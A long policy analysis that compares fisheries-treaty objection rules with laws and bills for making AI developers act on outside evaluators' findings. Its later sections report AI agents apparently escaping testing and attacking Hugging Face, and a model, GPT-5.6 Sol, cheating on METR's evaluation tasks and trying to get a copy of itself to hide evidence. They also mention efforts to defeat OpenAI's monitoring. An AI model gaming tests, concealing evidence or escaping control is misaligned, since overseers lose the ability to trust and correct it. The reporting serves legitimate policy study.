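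The treaty of the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO), in force since 2012, gives members 60 days to object to a decision. A member can object only on the grounds that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the treaty or related international law. Finding a limit too strict is not a valid ground.

The objector must also adopt alternative measures that are "equivalent in effect" to the decision and start on the same date. A review panel must form within 30 days after the objection period ends and report within another 45 days. When one country objects, it chooses one of the panel's three members, the commission's chair chooses another, and the two agree on the third.

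The main fish at stake is Chilean jack mackerel. Catches peaked at five million tonnes in 1995 and then collapsed, according to the SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013). By the end of 2010, scientists estimated that the spawning stock was 3% of what it would have been without fishing. The treaty was not yet in force, so the countries relied on voluntary limits. They agreed to cut their 2011 catches by 40% from the 2010 level, but four delegations refused, and China offered a 30% cut instead.

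Once the treaty was in force, the commission could impose a limit by a three-quarters majority if it failed to reach consensus. It adopted its first limit in February 2013. By September 2026, SPRFMO's *Article 17* page listed three objections, all about shares of the jack mackerel catch.

| | Russia, 2013 | Ecuador, 2018 | Russia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding catch limit for all members (tonnes) | 360,000 | 517,582 | 981,833 |
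| Objector's share (tonnes) | 0 | 1,377 | 32,649 |
| What the objector wanted (tonnes) | 19,944 | 6,500 | 35,452 |
| Did the panel find discrimination? | Yes | No | Yes, in the procedure |
| Was the objector's alternative equivalent? | No | No | Yes, after a reduction |
| Panel's recommendation | Fish only what others are likely to leave uncaught | No change | 33,974 tonnes |

**Russia in 2013.** The commission had divided the catch based on each country's 2010 catch. Russia reported 41,315 tonnes for 2010, all from one ship, the *Lafayette*. French inspectors had boarded the ship early that year and found no fishing gear, and they later concluded it was a converted oil tanker used for processing fish. Peru's records showed that four Peruvian vessels had transferred 31,275 tonnes to it. The commission disregarded Russia's figure, which left Russia with no quota.

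The panel could not tell where the remaining 10,000 tonnes or so had come from. But it decided that doubts about one ship's data did not justify giving nothing to a country with a long history in the fishery, especially when the other countries gained from its exclusion. It also rejected Russia's solution, which was a promise to stop fishing when the total catch reached 360,000 tonnes. This largely protected the stock, but Russia would still have been catching fish that other countries had been promised.

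New Zealand argued that no quota for Russia could be equivalent, because any tonnage Russia received would raise the total or reduce another party's share. *Implementing Article 28 of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement*, a legal article on the case, judges the review positively overall but describes a dilemma in the requirement for an equivalent measure. If equivalence means leaving every number unchanged, a country could prove that the commission had discriminated against it and still get nothing.

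To get around this, the panel recommended that Russia start fishing only once the year's catch was likely to fall short of 360,000 tonnes, and stop when the total reached that figure. Russia could therefore get some fish without taking any from the others. Reported catches for the year came to 353,123 tonnes.

In 2018, Ecuador wanted a quota of 6,500 tonnes, the least it thought would support one fishing vessel. It argued that the SPRFMO commission had relied only on past catches, which put a developing country with no record in the fishery at a disadvantage. The review panel, which included Ecuador's own appointee, rejected both grounds of its objection (SPRFMO Review Panel, *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel*, 2018). The commission had first given Ecuador a quota in 2015, although Ecuador had no history of catching the fish on the high seas, so past catches could not have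 been the only criterion.

Ecuador proposed to take the extra fish from the 58,418 tonnes that the commission had set aside for Peru's and Ecuador's national waters. The panel found that this would raise the binding limit and risk a larger total catch. Ecuador had also transferred its whole quota to Chile every year since 2015. It transferred the 2018 quota a few weeks before it objected.

Ecuador lost, but the panel encouraged the other members to accommodate it in later negotiations. In 2020 Ecuador received a new percentage of the catch and agreed to apply the limit in its own waters. By 2023 its quota was 12,570 tonnes. The objection may have helped by drawing attention to Ecuador's case, though the growing fish stock also made it easier for the other members to be generous.

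In 2023 Russia objected to the commission's plan to increase Chile's share, admit three newcomers and cut every other country's percentage by about 8%. Thirteen members had voted for the plan, and China, Peru and Russia had voted against it. Russia's quota still rose in tonnes because the total was growing, but Russia wanted to keep its old percentage. China also objected, but withdrew its objection about six weeks later.

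According to the SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023), only six members had made significant catches since 2017, and three of them had voted against the plan. The other ten had all voted for it, although they either had no quota or mostly transferred it. The commission had spent five days negotiating shares that were meant to last ten years. The panel found that this hurried process had unjustifiably discriminated against Russia. It set Russia's limit at 33,974 tonnes, 15% more than its 2022 quota, and confirmed that the limits on the total catch still applied to it.

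Russia got 1,325 tonnes more than the quota the commission had given it, an increase equal to 0.13% of the binding limit. It therefore got some relief from an unfair procedure at almost no risk to the stock. A right of free objection would have let Russia choose its own figure.

### Did the conditions protect the fish?

SPRFMO's limits have largely worked. Between 2013 and 2017, reported catches exceeded the binding limit only in 2014, by 1.3%. By 2018 the jack mackerel stock was almost rebuilt for the first time since the 1980s, and the 2018 panel praised members for keeping their increases modest and following scientific advice.

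The objection rules can't be credited with much of the stock's growth. The limits were strict, and natural changes in the ocean may have helped. Members also had less reason to object once the stock was growing, because the limit for the whole stock rose from 438,000 tonnes in 2013 to 1,080,000 in 2023. Three listed objections in about 14 years could mean that the conditions deter weak objections or that most members were content.

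The larger overshoots came from Peru, which didn't need to object because it had not agreed to apply the binding limit in its national waters. There, SPRFMO can only recommend that catches "should" stay within the total set for the whole stock. According to members quoted by the 2023 panel, Peru's catches pushed the combined catch over that total in four consecutive years, by 6.6% in 2022. Conditions on objections do little if a member can do most of its fishing where the limit doesn't bind.

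Objections also did not stop the commission from departing from scientific advice. For 2023, its scientists recommended a precautionary increase of 15%, to no more than 1,035,000 tonnes. The commission raised the limit for the whole stock by 20%, to 1,080,000 tonnes, about 4% above the recommendation. It argued that the scientists' analysis could also support the higher figure. The larger total made the deal easier to accept because Chile and the newcomers could get more fish without any other country losing tonnes. No member objected to the extra 45,000 tonnes, which were 34 times as much as Russia gained from its objection.

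An objection procedure is designed for a member that wants more freedom. The members best placed to object to a loose catch limit have little reason to do so, because they would have to catch less under a tighter one. For the same reason, someone other than the developer would need the right to challenge a lenient AI threshold.

### When every member must agree

Some organisations avoid opt-outs by requiring consensus, which SPRFMO's treaty defines as the absence of any formal objection when the commission takes the decision. Members then have no obvious excuse for ignoring a limit they all agreed to, but any one of them can block a limit from being adopted.

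SPRFMO's members adopted all three of the disputed measures by vote after failing to reach consensus. In 2018, thirteen voted in favour, one was absent, and only Ecuador voted against. Under a strict consensus rule, Ecuador could have blocked the entire 517,582-tonne limit over a dispute involving about 5,100 tonnes. It might have settled for less than it wanted, or the others might have met its demands to save the measure. Either way, the country with the least to lose from having no limit would have had the most bargaining power.

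The whaling moratorium could not have passed under consensus either, since four governments opposed it strongly enough to object. Norway's exemption is a real drawback of the voting rule, but with a veto, Norway and the other objectors could have kept commercial whaling open to every member.

A single party can block a treaty amendment for years. An amendment that the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC) adopted in 2004 had still not taken effect 13 years later because Russia maintained an objection, according to NEAFC's *36th Annual Meeting Report* (2017). The North Atlantic Salmon Conservation Organization (NASCO) has stricter rules. Amending its treaty takes a unanimous vote and then ratification by every party, according to its *Proposed Position Paper on Convention Change* (2025). These rules apply to treaty amendments rather than annual catch limits, and governments have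 good reason to make a treaty harder to change than a quota. But the rules also make a weak objection procedure hard to fix, because the members that benefit from it can block the change.

In the mackerel dispute, too, no majority could impose a division of the catch. Similarly, if a shared AI threshold required every leading developer's consent, the company furthest behind on safeguards could hold out for a looser threshold or for none.

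### Features that decide the outcome

The three treaties differ most in what they demand of the objector.

| Feature | Whaling commission | NAFO since 2017 | SPRFMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Any | Objector must explain its reasons | Discrimination or conflict with the law |
| Does the disputed limit bind the objector during review? | No, and there is no review | No | No, but the rest of the decision does |
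| Who reviews the objection? | Nobody | An ad hoc panel | A panel chosen by both sides |
| What must the objector do meanwhile? | Nothing | Defend its objection | Apply an equivalent measure |

**Permitted grounds.** Narrow grounds rule out objections based only on cost, but they should still let a party challenge a bad decision. SPRFMO's panels, for example, twice found that the commission had treated Russia unfairly. An AI developer should probably be able to object that an evaluator's test was faulty or that the evaluator judged a rival more leniently. Losing revenue from a delayed release should not be sufficient grounds.

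A deadline for objecting makes it clear which rules apply to each member, but it restrains members less if the limit is renewed every year, because each renewal gives them a new chance to object. Ecuador did not object when the commission fixed its percentage in 2017. When it objected in 2018, Chile and Peru argued that it was too late, but the panel treated the 2018 measure as a new decision. AI developers release new models every few months, so an evaluator that issued a separate finding for each model would give them repeated chances to raise the same objection.

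**Whether the limit applies during review**

SPRFMO's panels reported four to five months after the commission's vote. That is quick for an international dispute, but by the time of the 2023 hearing, boats had already caught about 67% of the year's total for the whole stock. If an AI developer could release a model during the review, a ruling four months later would be too late to prevent harm.

A review panel chosen by both sides is harder to dismiss than one chosen only by the body that set the limit. OpenAI's clause on rivals with weaker safeguards has no such check, because the company itself decides whether it has met the conditions. The panel's conclusion must also change what the objector is allowed to do. Otherwise, the objector can lose the argument and carry on, as Wiseman feared at NAFO.

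Requiring an objector to adopt an equivalent measure while its objection is reviewed removes much of the gain from objecting. If an evaluator told a developer to withhold a model, for example, the developer might propose releasing it only to a small group of vetted users until a panel had ruled. Judging equivalence would be much harder than in fishing, where a panel can compare two tonnages. A reviewer would have to estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk, and the safer default would be to keep the evaluator's original requirement in force until that was done.

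## Which laws can make a developer act on an outside finding?

Among the laws now in force, the EU's AI Act does the most to make developers act on outside findings. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can also tell the developer to fix or withdraw the model, and fine a developer that refuses. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that the US Congress hasn't passed, licensed outside organisations would judge whether those frameworks are good enough, and the Secretary of Commerce could stop work on a dangerous model.

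### Keeping a promise and meeting a standard

A law can require a developer to keep its own promises or to meet a standard that someone else sets. In the earlier example, the evaluator advised a 20% threshold, the developer adopted 40%, and its model scored 30%. A prosecutor could not act under a law that only enforces the developer's own framework, because the model scored below 40%, but a law with an outside standard would let someone object that the 40% threshold was too lax.

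Enforcing a company's own framework still has some value, because a developer that added no safeguards after the model scored 45% would be breaking the law as well as its own commitment. But this kind of law also gives developers a reason to keep the vague wording that is common in safety frameworks.

The table compares the main laws and the FRONTIER Act, whose routine duties and emergency orders work differently.

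| Law or bill | Who sets the threshold? | Who measures? | Who can order a halt? | Maximum penalty | How can the developer contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, subject to the Commission's review | The developer, outside evaluators under the code, and the Commission | The Commission, for models on the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Talks with the Commission, then the EU courts |
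| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | Nobody | $1 million per violation | Defend a lawsuit by the attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Defend a lawsuit by the attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, routine duties | The developer, subject to federal minimum requirements and an outside assessment | The developer, an auditor and a licensed verifier | Nobody directly, though a court can order compliance | $1 million per violation per day | Defend a lawsuit by federal or state attorneys general |
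| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Congress, through the test of "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Commerce | $10 million per violation per day, and prison for wilful violations | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then a federal court |

### State laws

SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also describe how they use outside evaluators and disclose how far those evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but the law doesn't require them to accept the evaluators' conclusions.

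Only the state attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework. The developer can loosen the framework for the future as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any reported injuries, so the incident probably didn't qualify on that ground. It might have qualified under a separate provision on models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

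New York came closer to setting an outside standard. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have applied that test regardless of the developer's own framework. The final version, agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, dropped the ban and was more like SB 53. It still required developers to publish a framework and report incidents, and it created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

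Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. An auditor may find a breach that a developer has missed or hidden, whereas California's attorney general has to learn of it some other way. But if auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, they will pass the developer with the 40% threshold.

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, address outside evaluators. SB 813 originally proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to certify developers, who would then gain some protection in court if their models injured someone. Certification was voluntary, so a developer that disliked the standards could decline it and go without the protection. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct. On those terms, neither bill would set a capability threshold or let an auditor halt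 a model.

### The European Commission's powers

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has this risk. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks, but the Act doesn't specify how capable a model may become. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply, and signatories define their own risk tiers.

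Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is for a developer that looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but couldn't appoint a qualified one. That developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

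Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, since repeating every test on a minor update would waste the time of the few evaluators. But the developer is the first to judge whether its new model is similar enough to an old one, and a developer in a hurry has an incentive to say it is.

The Commission can challenge that judgment. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model, and the Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a serious, well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

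Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a developer that doesn't comply with its request or refuses access for an evaluation. For a company with worldwide turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine is €900 million.

Before it requests any measures, the Commission can open a formal dialogue in which the developer offers its own commitments. If the Commission accepts these, it can make them binding and close the case. The developer can go to the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission's decision stays in force during the court case unless a court suspends it.

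An outside finding can therefore lead to a model's withdrawal in Europe, but the Commission decides and can disagree with its experts. Its power to restrict a model applies to the EU market, so a developer could withdraw a model from sale and keep using it in its own laboratories, where agents in training have already caused harm. The Commission has held these enforcement powers only since August, so there is little evidence of how readily it will use them.

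### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Obernolte argues in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would focus oversight on the largest developers and give them clear rules.

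The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, divides developers into three tiers. It counts revenue and spending over the previous three years, including those of affiliated companies. Developers in higher tiers also have all the duties of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duty added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model |
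| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework, with an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is adequate |

Each year, an auditor checks whether a large developer has kept to its framework. The auditor can see unredacted records and speak to staff, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor would catch a developer that crossed its own 40% threshold and did nothing, but the audit isn't meant to decide whether the threshold should have been 20%.

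A licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, would answer that second question. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license these organisations. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with the benchmarks and methods it will use. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only if the plan is adequate to keep models at "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

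Under the bill's definition of that phrase, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

This is an outside standard, but it works differently from a capability threshold. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, an expected loss of $10 billion. If a verifier compares only expected values, the model with $50 billion in expected benefits passes and the one with $5 billion fails, even though they are equally dangerous. A developer could also pass by making its model more useful instead of safer. The bill doesn't prescribe a formula, so a verifier might give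 extra weight to very large disasters, but then two verifiers could in good faith reach different answers about the same model.

The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for frameworks. These must address how developers identify their thresholds, so a future official might try to set a minimum level of strictness. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, describes the rule-making power as "narrow" and states that frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements. However, the section of the bill that requires developers to have a framework, and sets fines for breaching that duty, doesn't mention the minimum requirements. Congress would need to revise the wording to make them clearly enforceable.

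### After a bad assessment

At least every six months, a verifier would send its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold a bad report from the Under Secretary. The developer would also have to publish a redacted version within 30 days, and the Under Secretary could review the redactions if an official thought they were excessive.

If a verifier reports on 1 March that a developer's safeguards against biological weapons are too weak and recommends stronger filters, the developer has until 15 March to describe what it has done or plans to do about the recommendation. The verifier then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must send the opinion, the main findings and its framework to the Under Secretary by 31 March.

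The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to install the filters. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or not answering its report. A developer that answered on time and explained why it disagreed might owe no fine. The bill also covers the case where a developer doesn't carry out a fix the verifier recommended. If the model then fails, the verifier can keep its licence, provided the fix was adequate.

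Other parts of the bill suggest a duty to act. One provision refers to "corrective action obligations", and another requires the Under Secretary to write rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license". Those rules could make some recommendations compulsory. But the bill's list of violations that carry fines doesn't include disobeying them, so a developer could argue that it owes no penalty.

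The bill is stricter about false statements. If the developer tells the Under Secretary on 31 March that the filters are in place when they aren't, it has made a material misrepresentation and can be fined. A verifier that later finds the statement inaccurate has seven days to report it. Openly refusing to act could therefore be legally safer than falsely claiming to have acted, though it would leave the developer with a published finding against it.

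The developer also chooses its verifier. Suppose three organisations hold licences. Two want stronger safeguards once a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of attempts, and the third accepts success rates up to 35%. A developer whose model scores 30% has reason to hire the third. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check the findings, and must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected. That threat gives a verifier some reason to be strict, but it might not lose its licence until years after the developer has paid it.

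The bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This might help small nonprofits take on the work, since a single lawsuit could bankrupt them. The protection would also remove one of the usual penalties for a careless inspection.

### Emergency orders

A verifier that finds that inadequate safeguards pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The verifier can't halt a model itself, but the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. For example, the Secretary could limit the model to vetted users or allow it only with certain safeguards.

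The word "imminent" is less restrictive than it looks. The bill defines the term as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. The Secretary could therefore argue that a model poses a present risk even if any attack is likely to be years away. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and a court would have to decide.

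The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the danger is too urgent for that, the order can come first. The table follows a provisional order that the Secretary serves on 1 March.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 11 March | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
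| 10 April | If it asked on the last day, the deadline for the Secretary's decision |
| 15 April | The provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it |
| 9 July | A final order issued on 10 April expires unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary has to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. A hearing officer from the same department can preside, so the hearing is a weaker check than a court. The developer generally can't challenge a provisional order in court, although it can still argue that the law itself is unconstitutional.

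Once the Secretary issues a final order, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then appeal. The court has to move quickly, and it can overturn the order only if the Secretary acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it, whereas a government that objects to a treaty's fishing limit is usually exempt from it during the dispute.

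The deadlines also protect the developer. If the Secretary takes until 10 April to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the provisional order expires, and the Secretary can't issue another without materially different facts. Each final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding based on current evidence. A developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

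A company that kept a banned model running for 30 days could owe $300 million for a single continuing violation. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could also face up to ten years in prison. By default, an order would cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

Under the bill, the Secretary can't use the emergency power if a verifier finds that a developer's safeguards are poor but the danger isn't imminent. The Under Secretary can order more assessments, but the bill contains no clear power to order better safeguards. Many of the disagreements described earlier, such as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, would probably be cases of this kind.

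The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department, which used export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, could no longer use them because of such a risk. It might still be able to use them if it gave a different security reason.

### Too weak or too slow?

The bill requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model, but not to get a verifier's approval first, so anyone who wants the government to review models before release will find it too weak. OpenAI would almost certainly count as a very large developer, and it could still have released GPT-6 Astra while UK AISI was running follow-up tests. A verifier that learned of AISI's findings might have had to report within seven days that its earlier assessment no longer held, but the model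 could already have been in use by then.

A government reviewer would have more authority than a private verifier and wouldn't depend on the developer for business. But it would need staff who understand the newest models, and an administration friendly to the industry could tell it to approve everything. Private verifiers spread that risk across several organisations. The bill also leaves the strongest power, the emergency order, with the government.

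Developers might worry that there will be too few verifiers. Most experienced evaluators learned their work by cooperating with AI companies, and strict rules on independence could disqualify some of them. Each very large developer has to hire a verifier within a year after the first licence goes to an organisation that can take on a client. If five developers need a verifier and the only licensed one can take a single client, the other four could face daily fines for something they can't fix.

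The shortage could lead to rushed assessments or let the few available verifiers charge very high prices. It wouldn't directly delay releases, because developers don't need a verifier's approval. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty to hire a verifier would never begin. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are. A simple improvement would be to suspend the fines for developers that can show they searched for a verifier, as the EU's code does.

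The bill would also restrict state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier models. Rep. Trahan's office says this targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Ripon Advance reports that the sponsors want to avoid differing state rules. The bill would hold very large developers to a tougher standard than SB 53 does, but states could no longer add stricter audits if the federal verifiers proved lenient. State attorneys general could still opt in to help enforce the federal rules.

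Under the bill, any loss of control over a model would count as a critical safety incident, whether or not it injured anyone, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it. Developers would clearly have to report a repeat of the Hugging Face attack.

None of this is in force. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan lists no later step. In mid-November, Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that members of Congress were still debating AI regulation, including a proposal for independent security audits. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

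### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company the foundation oversees, under much older laws over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. Reuters reports that this is the first lawsuit by a state over cyberattacks by OpenAI's models.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The state says OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during tests. Attorney General Bonta has spoken of "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI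 as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents carried out the attack. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The delay supports the claim that OpenAI's monitoring was poor, but it doesn't prove that the company knew its safeguards would fail.

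The suit brings one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. On the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

The complaint's cover page cites the statutes behind those two claims but not SB 53, and news reports of the suit don't describe a separate SB 53 claim. SB 53 could still matter, because the state can use a breach of another law to show that a business practice was unlawful. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, such a failure would be the kind of conduct SB 53 prohibits.

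The older laws may be more useful than SB 53. SB 53 allows a fine for breaking a framework, but a judge who finds a public nuisance can order the company to end it. Such an order could cover how OpenAI isolates and monitors models during training, which SB 53 largely leaves to the developer.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also seeks the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each misled customer as a violation. The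 court order and the loss of profits are likely to matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions. He added that the company would continue to work with the attorney general's office.

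The two sides disagree about how cooperative OpenAI has been. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company before suing it. The subpoena was served in September according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and in October according to IBTimes UK. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even a state with subpoena power has had trouble getting the facts that an embedded evaluator would need. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to withhold some material, such as protecting its systems.

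No court has ruled on any of the state's claims. To win, California has to prove that OpenAI broke the law, which is harder than showing that an evaluator had warned it or that its safeguards failed. The case also concerns past incidents. A victory could force OpenAI to test its models more safely, but it wouldn't automatically give an outside evaluator a say over the next release.

Other states are still investigating. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Alabama had earlier joined several other states in a letter demanding answers from OpenAI. Reuters reports that multiple attorneys general are looking into breaches tied to the company's models. Eight states have also sued OpenAI for allegedly harming ChatGPT users, but those cases don't involve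 capability thresholds.

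## What makes an outside finding hard to ignore?

Even where a law lets an authority act on an outside finding, a developer can dispute the measurement, question the evaluator's independence or accept the penalty. A finding is hardest to ignore when the test is sound, the evaluator doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, and the penalty for ignoring the finding outweighs the gain. AI evaluators do best on the second condition, though only some of them meet it, and the evidence on the other two is weak.

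### Measuring GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) reported in June on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time.

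Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it used trial submissions to get information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored these attempts. The last two columns of the table compare the estimates with two invented thresholds.

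| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Above 50 hours? | Above 100 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | Yes |

How an evaluator scores cheating can change a model's measured capability. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails four times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% (two out of six) if the evaluator excludes the cheating attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The task is within the model's 50% time horizon only under the last rule.

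If a law required safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, OpenAI could point to the standard method, which puts even the top of Sol's interval at 40 hours. Someone who left out the attempts in which Sol cheated would get an estimate above the threshold, but with an interval so wide that Sol could easily be under it. Both could honestly base their case on the same recorded attempts.

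The standard method is defensible because a model that cheats on a task hasn't shown that it can do the work. But the model may have been able to finish the task honestly, so for a threshold meant to catch dangerous models, 11.3 hours is better read as a minimum. Perversely, a model that cheats more can also get a lower score under this method and stay below the threshold.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. From these it concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, and so it did not believe that Sol had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That may well be right, but part of the evidence came from the company being evaluated. OpenAI could also legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR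 says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had detected several incidents and told METR about them, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. Much less misbehavior in a future model might worry METR more, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

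That reassurance depended partly on OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR's *Updates* page reports that in October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat the monitoring system. They found several new vulnerabilities. This makes the absence of worse incidents less informative, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI had missed anything serious in June.

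### Is evaluation mature enough to bind anyone?

Sol's results support the view that evaluators' measurements are too unreliable to have legal force. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time-horizon benchmark has become a widely watched sign of AI progress but isn't designed well enough for that role. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available". Both could be right, since the best available measure can still be too poor to justify stopping a company from releasing a product.

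Tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions, have drawn similar criticism. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that researchers at UK AISI called for more rigorous methods. One critic quoted there accepts using alarming demonstrations to persuade policymakers but wants those demonstrations judged separately from scientific benchmarks. A single demonstration proves that a model can scheme, but to apply a threshold, an evaluator also has to know how often the model schemes and under what conditions.

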